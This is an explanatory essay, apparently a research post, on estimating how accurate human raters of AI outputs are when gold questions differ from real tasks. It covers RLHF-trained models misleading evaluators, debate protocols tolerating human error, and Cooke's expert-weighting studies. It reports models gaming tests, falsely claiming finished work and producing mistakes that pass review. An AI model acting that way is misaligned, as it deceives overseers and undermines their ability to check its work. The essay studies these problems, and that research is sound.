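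Training made the model's mistakes harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. The programs it wrote were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One passed all four evaluator-written tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

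The researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Approval of wrong answers rose much less under this reward, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for question answering were not given the passage. A reward model given only the question, the options and an argument can't identify the correct answer, so it can only reward arguments that sound good.

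The model in training also saw only the beginning of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as not containing enough information to answer the question. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. In the critics' own runs of the original code, it learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

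They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena preferences, this time giving both models the full passage, using a newer language model that could read it, and asking for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result may also depend on the older model or how it was prompted.

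The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained the model in only one of the three setups. They found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not rerun that task. They accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they used flawed reward models on purpose, because real raters can't check a long passage for every answer either, and that they never directly rewarded deceiving human evaluators. They add that many companies also cut long inputs to save computing power. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and that later papers had cited it as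 a natural example of the problem.

The critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about how often ordinary training makes models more misleading. It matters less for whether an old accuracy figure can be trusted. Whatever caused the model to change, the evaluators approved more wrong answers afterward, so their accuracy on the earlier answers would have been a poor guide to their accuracy on the later ones.

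*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Approval and misleading language rose together, but these figures don't measure how often the language fooled anyone.

### Allowing for a fixed share of human errors

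One response is to design AI training that still works when people are wrong about some things. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI applies this idea to debate, in which two AI systems argue and people answer the questions that settle the argument.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Under the proposed rule, Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*.

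If people are wrong on at most an *ε*-fraction of the answers, Bob can correct all their mistakes, so Alice can't use those mistakes to win with a false statement. The drawback is that Bob can also overturn correct answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever *ε*-fraction of the answers he overturns.

Suppose that *ε* is 1% and Alice has five arguments, each of which would be enough to prove the statement. If each depends on a different set of questions that makes up 0.3% of *μ*, Bob would have to overturn 1.5% to defeat all five, which the rule forbids. If Alice has only three such arguments, Bob can defeat them all by overturning 0.9%, so he wins even if the statement is true.

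This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving says it is less clear what happens with realistic ones. Bob also can't list every question to overturn, because the list would be far too long. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The developer first tests the copy on random questions from *μ* to check that it doesn't overturn too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate starts, which could be very difficult.

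### Natural questions and debate questions

The assumption also depends on whether *μ* describes the questions people normally receive or the ones trained debaters ask them. These could be very different, because debaters can steer towards questions that people get wrong. The frequency-ratio limit applies here too, so an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions could rise to as much as 100% in debate if debate makes some questions 100 times as common.

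Irving points out that a developer can always watch the debaters to see what they ask, but may not know the distribution of natural questions. A low human error rate is still an assumption for both kinds of question.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument and the evidence that might support it. The argument requires a limit on systematic human errors, but not on random ones. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's judgments with known answers, but the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. In those subjects, researchers could check for known biases, but they could miss unknown ones. It is also unclear what level of systematic error would be low enough.

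The sketch also replaces the human judge with a model that imitates one, which adds a second source of error. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions and the model differs from them on another 2%, up to 3% of the verdicts could be wrong. Both figures would again have to be measured on the questions that debaters actually ask.

### Can anyone measure ε?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would answer in a debate have no known true answers to check theirs against.

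Dai also gives an example where the rule might make debate useless. Suppose the judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Very few of all possible programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could overturn every relevant answer without using up the allowance. Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle. Dai isn't sure how closely this resembles debates with human judges.

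Irving replies that there are roughly two options. The first is to compare ordinary answers with those from larger teams of experts with more time, which will be more accurate for some questions. This gives some idea of *ε* if *μ* is known, though Irving admits that *μ* is hard to know. The second, which Irving concedes "isn't amazing", is for developers to raise *ε* until debates stop being useful for a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly.

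The first option answers Dai's objection, but only for questions where better-resourced teams don't make the same mistakes. The second doesn't measure human error. If people are wrong on 5% of the questions but debates stop being useful once *ε* exceeds 2%, the developer would settle on a value below 2%, and Bob couldn't correct all the mistakes. Irving's reply doesn't address the example of the computer programs.

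Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objects that a single error rate is too simple because people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated. Fatigue mostly produces random errors, while manipulation can push many people's errors in the same direction. An *ε* measured on rested volunteers could therefore be too low for people whom a debater is trying to persuade.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, still includes the question of whether one debater can block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

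### Mistakes that pass human review

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI apply the same concern to AI systems that do research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the work of making later AI systems safe, while people review the results. Some of this work has no clear standard of success, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed.

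Bowkis and colleagues argue that training puts AI agents under much more pressure to win reviewers' approval than human researchers face. As the mistakes that reviewers notice become rarer, the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that reviewers miss. In the worked example above, after a single round, the rater no longer rejects any wrong answers.

Some of the mistakes may also be ones that people rarely make. An agent might put a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. AI agents can also produce research much faster than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly.

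Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI research that has passed human review could therefore contain more errors than comparable human research. They don't measure this, but they cite evidence that models behave worse on harder tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. Evaluators caught these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show how often reviewers miss mistakes in ordinary research.

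In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may come too late for AI safety research, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe might release it before anyone finds the mistake. They conclude that training directly on human approval isn't enough for this work.

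## Under what assumptions does the estimate carry over?

A gold score can mislead because the developer filtered the questions, because they leave out tasks that fool people, or because training has changed the AI's answers. One pair of formulas covers all of these cases. Sort the tasks into kinds, narrow enough that a rater has the same chance of being right on every task of a kind, and call that chance *a*ₖ for kind *k*. If kind *k* makes up a share *g*ₖ of the gold questions and a share *t*ₖ of the target tasks, then

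gold accuracy = Σ *g*ₖ*a*ₖ

target accuracy = Σ *t*ₖ*a*ₖ.

To estimate a rater's accuracy on the target tasks from their accuracy on the gold questions, a developer has to know how common each kind of task is among the target tasks. Every kind of target task also has to occur among the gold questions, which statisticians call overlap. Finally, the rater has to be as accurate on a target task as on a gold question of the same kind, which won't be true if they recognise the gold questions and try harder on them.

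In practice, nobody knows the true kinds of task. A developer can record a task's length or subject, but not whether it will fool people, so the estimate has to rely on an assumption. The assumptions below are ordered from strongest to weakest. The weaker ones are easier to believe but support less precise conclusions about target accuracy.

### The gold questions are a random sample of the target tasks

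If a developer draws the gold questions at random from the target tasks, *g*ₖ equals *t*ₖ on average for every kind, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Gold accuracy then estimates target accuracy directly, and the confidence interval covers the remaining uncertainty.

One can check whether the gold questions are a random sample by looking at how the developer chose and filtered them. Suppose a developer draws 200 tasks but drops the 50 that the expert can't settle. A rater who gets 138 of the other 150 right has a gold accuracy of 92%, but their accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 69% to 94%. One can also compare the gold questions with the other tasks on length, subject or how often raters agree. A clear difference would show that the sample isn't random, but similar figures wouldn't prove that it is.

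Raters' systematic errors don't bias the estimate here if the answer key comes from someone who doesn't make the same errors, because tasks that mislead raters are about as common in the sample as in the job.

### The tasks differ only in features that the developer has recorded

Suppose the gold questions are mostly about short responses and the target tasks mostly about long ones. A developer who has recorded the length can give each gold question a weight that makes up for the difference:

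| Kind of response | Share of gold questions | Share of target tasks | Weight | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 95% |
| Long | 10% | 60% | 6 | 65% |

The rater's gold accuracy is 92%, but the reweighted figure is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%. In general, let *x*ᵢ stand for the recorded features of gold question *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the rater got it right and 0 otherwise. With *n* gold questions,

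estimated target accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ, where *w*(*x*) = *t*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 20 of 200 gold questions are about long responses, and each of those 20 counts six times. The margin of error is then about 13 points either way, compared with about 6 points for 200 questions drawn at random from the target tasks. The 200 badly matched questions give about as precise an estimate as 43 well-matched ones.

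The same weights work for true-positive and false-positive rates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, use them to estimate these rates for a program that identifies patients with rheumatoid arthritis from their health records. Doctors have checked the diagnosis for some patients in the original group but for none in the new one. For a rater, the estimated true-positive rate would be the total weight of the flawed gold items the rater flagged, divided by the total weight of all the flawed gold items. Wang and colleagues warn that this works poorly if the weights are wrong. Their own method adds a model that predicts the diagnosis, and its estimate is sound in large samples if either the weights or the prediction model is right. But it still requires patients with the same recorded features to be equally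 likely to have the disease in both groups.

A developer can test the assumption for raters by having an expert check a few target tasks of each kind and comparing the rater's accuracy on them with their accuracy on gold questions of the same kind. An easier test is to reweight one set of gold questions to predict accuracy on another set written by someone else.

Reweighting fails when misleading tasks have the same recorded features as ordinary ones. Suppose a third of the long target responses contain a persuasive mistake, raters judge only 20% of those correctly, and the developer has filtered such cases out of the gold set. Accuracy on long responses is then 50% instead of 65%, and target accuracy is 68% instead of 77%. Giving the long gold questions more weight doesn't help, because none of them contains this kind of mistake.

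### Accuracy follows a known curve

If the gold questions include none of a certain kind, *g*(*x*) is zero for that kind and no finite weight can make up for the gap. A developer could instead fit a curve, such as the item response formula, to the gold questions and extend it to harder tasks. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, discuss this kind of extrapolation in a different setting. They estimate how well a new way of choosing actions, such as medical treatments, would have worked, using records from an old way that never took some of those actions. They call the assumption that a model can extrapolate accurately to cases with no data "strong and unverifiable".

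A developer can test a curve by fitting it without the hardest gold questions and then predicting accuracy on them. An accurate prediction supports the curve up to that difficulty, but the target tasks may be harder still. Predictions for harder tasks depend heavily on the curve's slope, as in the earlier example.

Khan and colleagues propose limiting how steeply accuracy can change with difficulty, which is a weaker assumption than a known curve. Suppose a rater gets 75% of the hardest gold questions right, and the untested tasks are two units harder. If accuracy can change by at most 10 points per unit, the rater's accuracy on those tasks must be between 55% and 95%. With a limit of 5 points per unit, the range is 65% to 85%, and with 20 points it is 35% to 100%. A developer can report several such ranges to show readers how much the conclusion depends on the chosen limit.

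Both the curve and the limit can fail when raters make systematic errors. The item response formula doesn't allow for misleading tasks, and a limit on how steeply accuracy falls with difficulty doesn't hold if a small change makes a task misleading. For example, raters who are 75% accurate on one proof could be only 25% accurate on another that looks hardly more difficult but contains a tempting, invalid step.

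### Accuracy never rises with difficulty

A developer could assume only that accuracy never rises with difficulty, without assuming a particular shape for the curve. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, build this assumption into a model of two-option questions. The questions share a single order of difficulty, and no worker is more accurate on a harder question than on an easier one. Under this assumption, a rater who gets 75% of the hardest gold questions right can't do better than 75% on anything harder.

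The developer also needs to tell which tasks are harder without knowing their answers. A task's length, the time an expert needs for it, or an AI model's lack of confidence could indicate difficulty. To test one of these measures, the developer can sort the gold questions by it and check whether each rater's accuracy falls as the measure increases. The Google DeepMind fact-checking results are consistent with using AI confidence, since people did worse on sentences where the AI was less confident.

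Misleading tasks can be misplaced when tasks are put in order of difficulty. The students Koriat tested answered misleading questions faster and more confidently when they were wrong. A developer who treats quick, confident answers as a sign of an easy question would therefore expect high accuracy on the misleading questions, where accuracy is lowest.

The assumption sets no lower limit on accuracy. Shah and colleagues add one by assuming that every worker is right at least half the time on every question, and they cite studies in which crowd workers did no worse than chance. Without an assumption like this, the ratings would fit workers who are usually wrong just as well as workers who are usually right, as with estimates based on agreement. The lower limit seems reasonable for questions that people don't know how to answer, but it is false for misleading questions like Koriat's.

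### Only the ranking of raters carries over

The weakest assumption is that the rater who is better on the gold questions is also better on the target tasks. Shah and colleagues also make this assumption in their model, which ranks workers in a single order that holds for every question. With this assumption alone, a developer can decide whose answers to use but can't estimate how accurate those answers are.

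For each possible group size, Shah and colleagues' method for ranked workers takes that many workers from the top of the list and counts the questions on which their votes lean clearly to one side. It picks the size with the highest count and uses that group's majority vote on every question. They prove that the result is close to the best that any method could achieve, even one given each worker's exact chance of being right on each question.

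The guarantee's measure of success gives hard questions little weight. A mistake counts for 0.64 if every worker has a 90% chance of being right on that question, 0.04 if every worker has a 60% chance, and nothing if they are all guessing. A developer who needs correct answers to the hardest questions therefore gets little reassurance from the guarantee.

One can test the assumption by ranking the raters separately on easy and hard gold questions and comparing the two rankings. Each ranking needs to be based on enough questions, because raters of quite different ability can score nearly the same on filtered gold questions, as in the earlier example.

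Systematic error can reverse the ranking of raters. In Koriat's model, where people follow the majority of the clues they recall, a rater who recalls more clues does better on ordinary questions and worse on misleading ones. Suppose one rater recalls nine clues and another recalls five. If 70% of the clues to a question point to the right answer, the first rater is right 90% of the time and the second 84%. If 70% point to the wrong answer, the first is wrong 90% of the time and the second 84%.

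### Why every method needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that collecting more of the same data can't replace these assumptions. It studies classifiers rather than raters, with labelled examples from a source and unlabelled examples from a target, which correspond to gold questions and target tasks. Even with unlimited data of both kinds, no method can work out every classifier's accuracy on the target without further assumptions about how the source and target differ. Together with the data, those assumptions must leave only one possible rule linking the target examples to their correct labels.

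The proof uses two rules, A and B, that fit all the data the developer has seen but disagree about some of the target examples. A classifier that gives each of those examples the label that is less likely under A than under B makes more mistakes if A is true than if B is true. Since both rules fit the data, the developer can't tell which error rate is the real one.

The same reasoning applies to raters, because it depends only on the tasks, the answers given and the correct answers. As in the earlier example of shared mistakes, if the raters all agree on a group of untested tasks, the ratings and the gold scores would be the same whether those shared answers were right or wrong.

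The result means that no method works for every rater and every kind of difference between the gold questions and the job. Accuracy can still be worked out in some cases. For example, a rater who tosses a coin is right on about half of all two-option tasks, whatever the correct answers are.

Garg and colleagues also show that two common assumptions can give different error rates from the same data. To see this with raters, suppose half the responses in a gold set are long, and 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are flawed. A rater who never flags anything is right on 60% of the gold questions. The target tasks have no answer key, but the developer can see that 60% of the responses are long.

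- If long and short responses are each flawed as often as before, 44% of the target responses are flawed, and the rater's accuracy is 56%.
- If flaws have become more common, but flawed and sound responses are each as likely to be long as before (75% and 33%), then 64% are flawed, and the rater's accuracy is 36%.

The developer needs more information than the lengths to choose between the two figures. They might choose the lower one after learning that the AI system has got worse, or the higher one after learning that users have simply started to ask for longer answers.

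Garg and colleagues use confidence to estimate the error rate on target tasks without an answer key. They choose a confidence threshold on the labelled data so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. The share of target answers below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the target. In their experiments on classifiers, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but its estimates were still far off when the target contained new subgroups. With raters, it would fail on any task that makes people confident in wrong answers.

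A few known answers from the target tasks are sometimes enough to show whether the estimate carries over. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies when a classifier can be adapted to new data without new labels, assuming that some shared feature links the old data to the new. Suppose that raters do well on short, simple gold questions and badly on long, technical ones, and that the target tasks are short and technical. The gold scores can't show whether accuracy depends on length or on technical content. Adding some short technical questions to the gold set would show which. If the developer can't do that, an expert has to check some target tasks, but a small number should be enough to decide between the two explanations.

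### Limits instead of a single figure

A developer who doesn't want to guess about untested tasks can report a range. Suppose the gold questions resemble only 70% of the target tasks, and the raters' reweighted accuracy on those tasks is 85%. Those tasks add 0.7 × 85% = 59.5 points to target accuracy, and the other 30% add between 0 and 30 points. Target accuracy is therefore between 59.5% and 89.5%.

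*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the data are compatible with more than one value. According to the textbook, Cochran used worst-case limits in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often very wide. Such limits are more useful when little data is missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) applies the idea to medical treatments that some groups of patients always or never receive. It combines worst-case limits for those groups with an estimate for the other patients, so the range is only as wide as the share of patients in those groups.

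Susmann and colleagues also treat thinly covered groups as if there were no data on them. If a kind of task makes up 2% of the job and has one gold question, that single answer can move the estimate by two points. Leaving the question out widens the range by two points, but the estimate no longer depends on one chance answer. Leaving out more of these groups widens the range further and shrinks the margin of error, so Susmann and colleagues look for the cut-off that gives the narrowest interval overall.

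These limits are not a confidence interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about similar limits for partly checked AI output. If the 85% comes from 200 well-matched gold questions, sampling error adds about 3.5 points at each end, widening the range to 56–93%. With 20,000 questions the range would shrink almost to 59.5–89.5%, but more questions about the covered 70% could not make it narrower than that.

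Assumptions about the untested tasks can. Suppose that raters get 75% of the hardest gold questions right and that all the tasks have two options:

| Assumption about the untested 30% | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% to 89.5% |
| Accuracy no higher than 75% | 59.5% to 82% |
| Accuracy no higher than 75% and no lower than 50% | 74.5% to 82% |

The lower limit rises by 15 points only because we assume that raters do at least as well as guessing. If they were right on 33% of the untested tasks, as Koriat's students were on the misleading pictures, target accuracy would be 69.4%, below the limit of 74.5%. A few misleading tasks don't invalidate the limit, because raters only have to average at least 50% over all the untested tasks. If they are right on 25% of the misleading ones and 75% of the others, the limit holds until more than half the untested tasks are misleading. Training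 an AI on the raters' approval could make that many tasks misleading. As with Irving's fraction *ε*, a developer needs a reason to believe the limit, and can't get it from the gold questions.

The upper limit is less vulnerable to shared mistakes, because such mistakes only lower accuracy. It fails if the untested tasks aren't harder than the tested ones.

One can also work backwards from the accuracy a project needs. To reach 80% overall, these raters would have to be right on about 68% of the untested tasks. A subject expert may find it easier to judge whether 68% is plausible than to guess the raters' exact accuracy.

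### What a wrong error rate does to the results

Developers often want to know how many of an AI system's outputs are flawed, and use the raters' error rates to correct the raw count. The calculation is the one used earlier to estimate the share of right answers from the approval rate. If raters flag a share *q* of the outputs, and TPR and FPR are their true-positive and false-positive rates, the share of flawed outputs is

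*π* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose raters flag 30% of the outputs, and the gold questions gave a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The estimated share of flawed outputs is then 0.2/0.8 = 25%. If the target items are harder and the raters catch only 60% of the flaws in them, with the same false-positive rate, then the true share is 0.2/0.5 = 40%.

Among 1,000 outputs, the raters then miss 160 flawed ones instead of the 25 the developer expects. Of the 700 unflagged outputs, 23% are flawed instead of less than 4%. The developer can't detect this from the flag rate, because it is 30% in both cases.

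The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by the gap between the rates at which raters flag flawed and sound outputs. An error of one percentage point in the overall flag rate changes the estimate by 1.25 points when the gap is 0.8, and by two points when it is 0.5. If the two rates are equal, the gap is zero and the estimate is undefined.

In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply each rater's error rates from past projects to new ones that have no expert labels. They expect this to work because the rates describe "the labeler rather than the task". Their proofs assume that each rater has exactly the same two error rates on the old and new data, and that raters make mistakes independently of one another given the true answer. They call the transfer of error rates a mild requirement, but accept that it may not hold everywhere.

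One test of HERO used ratings of AI-generated 3D objects, a random subset of which experts had labelled. The experts' labels imply that about 24% of the objects were defective. The raters' majority vote gave an average estimate of 11%, and HERO gave 29%. Carrying over the error rates removed more than half of the majority vote's error, though it overshot. A simpler correction measured error rates using only the tenth of past items that experts had labelled. Those rates were poorly measured, and the resulting estimates varied widely between samples and averaged 7%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected majority vote.

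### Correcting one annotator's labels

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the correction in an audit of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an AI model had repeatedly misclassified. Some are probably there because their labels are wrong. About half the images come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. The others, mostly sketches and photographs from a collection called ObjectNet, had not been rechecked, so a volunteer judged 200 of them without seeing any AI output.

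The volunteer reached a decision on 143 of the images and judged 41% of their labels to be wrong. Guo had mixed in 30 ordinary ImageNet photographs with known answers. On these, the volunteer missed four of 14 wrong labels and never called a correct label wrong. Correcting the 41% for a true-positive rate of 10/14 and a false-positive rate of zero gives 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90%.

Much of the interval's width comes from there being only 14 wrong labels among the controls, so the true-positive rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The interval also doesn't allow for differences between the controls and the target images. Guo chose controls on which two earlier rounds of relabelling agreed, so they were probably clearer than the average photograph, and none was a sketch. If the volunteer missed a larger share of the wrong labels among the sketches than among the controls,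 the true share of wrong labels is above 57%. If they called 10% of the sketches' correct labels wrong, perhaps because they couldn't recognise an object, it is about 50%. For the 32 ObjectNet images, the correction raises the share of wrong labels from 66% to 92%, but Guo notes that some labels counted as wrong may belong to unrecognisable objects.

The same audit shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of controls. Two AI models also judged the images, and Guo corrected their joint verdicts on 323 images from the ImageNet half of the benchmark, using error rates from four sets of ImageNet images. Relabelling the 323 images gave a true rate of 32.4%. One of the four sets consisted of these same images, so its estimate of 32.5% is little evidence that the correction works. Error rates from randomly chosen images gave 32.4%. The other two sets, like the benchmark, contained images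 that AI classifiers fail on, and they gave 5.8% and 14.1%.

The main reason is the false-positive rates. Guo's figures imply that the models wrongly rejected about 3% of correct labels among the random images, but about 14% and 8% in the two sets of difficult images. Since the models flagged only 17% of the benchmark images, subtracting a false-positive rate of 14% left only about 3 points. A developer who chose the controls that most resembled the benchmark would have got the worst estimates.

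### When nobody knows how reliable the humans are

Guo had controls with known answers, but Choi and colleagues consider what happens without any. Suppose that people check an AI system's answers and accept 80% of them. If they never make mistakes, the system's accuracy is 80%. If they accept 85% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, its accuracy is 94%. If they accept 95% of correct answers and half of the wrong ones, it is 67%. When the checkers' reliability is unknown, the system's accuracy generally can't be determined from one judgment per answer, however many answers people check.

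Choi and colleagues mention repeated labels and expert adjudication as possible remedies. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, labels from two or more people per item are enough to recover each person's error rates. Shared mistakes remain a problem for this approach, as they were for the Maryland graduates' answers about their grades.

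## Have test scores predicted real performance in other fields?

Two older fields have had the same problem for decades. Engineers and public health agencies ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, and breast screening programmes need to know how many cancers their staff miss. Both fields score people on cases with known answers, and researchers in both have compared those scores with performance on other cases.

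### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a method for weighting each expert on a panel. Cooke named it the classical model, after classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, foodborne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Each panel answers two sets of questions. The target questions are about the unknown quantities that the analyst needs. The seed questions work like gold questions. They come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on foodborne illness. The experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was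 200.

Experts give ranges because people can rarely guess such a number exactly. For each quantity, an expert states a low, middle and high value, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to many seed questions should fall into the bands in roughly those proportions.

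The calibration score measures how well they do. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, set out the calculation. With *n* seed questions, *s*ᵢ for the share of true answers in band *i* and *p*ᵢ for the share expected there,

*D* = 2*n* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. Analysts compute it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation when there are as few as ten questions.

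Suppose there are ten seed questions. For expert A, the four bands contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, so *D* is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. For expert B, the counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2. Half the true answers lie outside the ranges that B was 90% certain would contain them, so *D* is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also includes a score for informativeness, which is higher when ranges are narrow. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles this score. If A's informativeness is 1 and B's ranges are half as wide as A's, B's weight is 0.014 × 2 = 0.028 and A's is 0.68 × 1 = 0.68, about 24 times as large. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to anyone below it. For each target question, the analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability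 distributions.

Calibration usually determines the experts' weights because it varies so much between experts. In 33 panels that Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In at least 12 of the panels, one expert received all the weight.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

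The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods on their 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, repeating this for every possible split. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to use eight for the weights and two for the test. They scored each method by multiplying its calibration by its informativeness.

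| Seed questions used to set the weights | Panels where performance weights did better (of 33) | Typical score, relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, tested on the same questions | 32 | 3.36 |
| 80%, tested on the rest | 26 | 1.44 |
| 50%, tested on the rest | 22 | 1.28 |
| 20%, tested on the rest | 19 | 1.25 |

Performance weights still do better on new questions, but by much less than on the seed questions, because some of the experts who scored best on the seed questions were lucky. For the same reason, a developer who hires the raters with the highest gold scores and then reports those scores as their accuracy overstates their accuracy.

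Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels with 530 experts. When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 panels, with a typical score 1.63 times as high. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. People who only want a single best estimate may care more about an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe. In 74% of its 75 million predictions, the middle estimate was closer to the truth with performance weights than with equal weights. Because those predictions come from overlapping splits of a few dozen panels, they amount to far fewer than 75 million separate tests.

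### The dispute over how to split the questions

Not everyone found that performance weights had an advantage. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) recounts the dispute. In 2008, Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 panels and found a significant advantage, then on 40 panels and found none.

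Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives the example of a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. Both did equally badly, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets 80% of the weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst tests this forecast on the omitted tail. The reverse happens when a head is left out. Over all ten tosses, the forecasts give the actual results about 1% of the probability that equal weights would give them.

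Holding out two questions in ten should cause a milder version of the same bias. In 2013, Cooke recommended setting the weights with fewer than half of the seed questions and keeping at least eight for the test. In 2017, Colson and Cooke preferred to use 80% for the weights, because weights based on fewer questions are unstable and differ from those a real study would use. The 26 successes in 33 panels with the 80% split would be very unlikely by chance, while the 19 successes with the 20% split would not be surprising. Performance weights still had the higher typical score at every split.

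Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the studies of 33 and 49 panels. Eggstaff and colleagues, who did not include Cooke, also found that performance weights did better, in 45 of 62 panels. Colson and Cooke report that several other teams' programs gave different results from the standard software, so the older negative findings are also hard to interpret.

### Held-out seed questions are still seed questions

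All these studies compare seed questions with other seed questions. Cooke mentions a few projects in which the target quantities later became known, but this is rare because people consult experts when they can't measure the quantities themselves. A random split makes the held-out questions a fair sample of the seed questions but not of the target questions, which may be harder or may mislead experts in different ways.

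Cooke and colleagues accept that their results might not extend to the target questions if experts differ only because of the circumstances in which they answered the seed questions, such as being tired that day. To test whether the differences were just luck, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times, so that every artificial expert was a mixture of real ones. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 panels. It did so in 20. Some experts really are better than others across a set of seed questions, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

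Better weights can't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes. Nane and Cooke studied 20 ice-sheet experts who had answered 16 seed questions, and looked at where the true answers fell within each expert's ranges. The question accounted for 55% of the variation in these positions, and the expert for about 2%. On two of the questions, all 20 experts' middle estimates were too low, so the middle estimate of any weighted average of their distributions would also be too low. The question also mattered more than the expert in the other large panels they examined.

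### Mammography tests and clinical results

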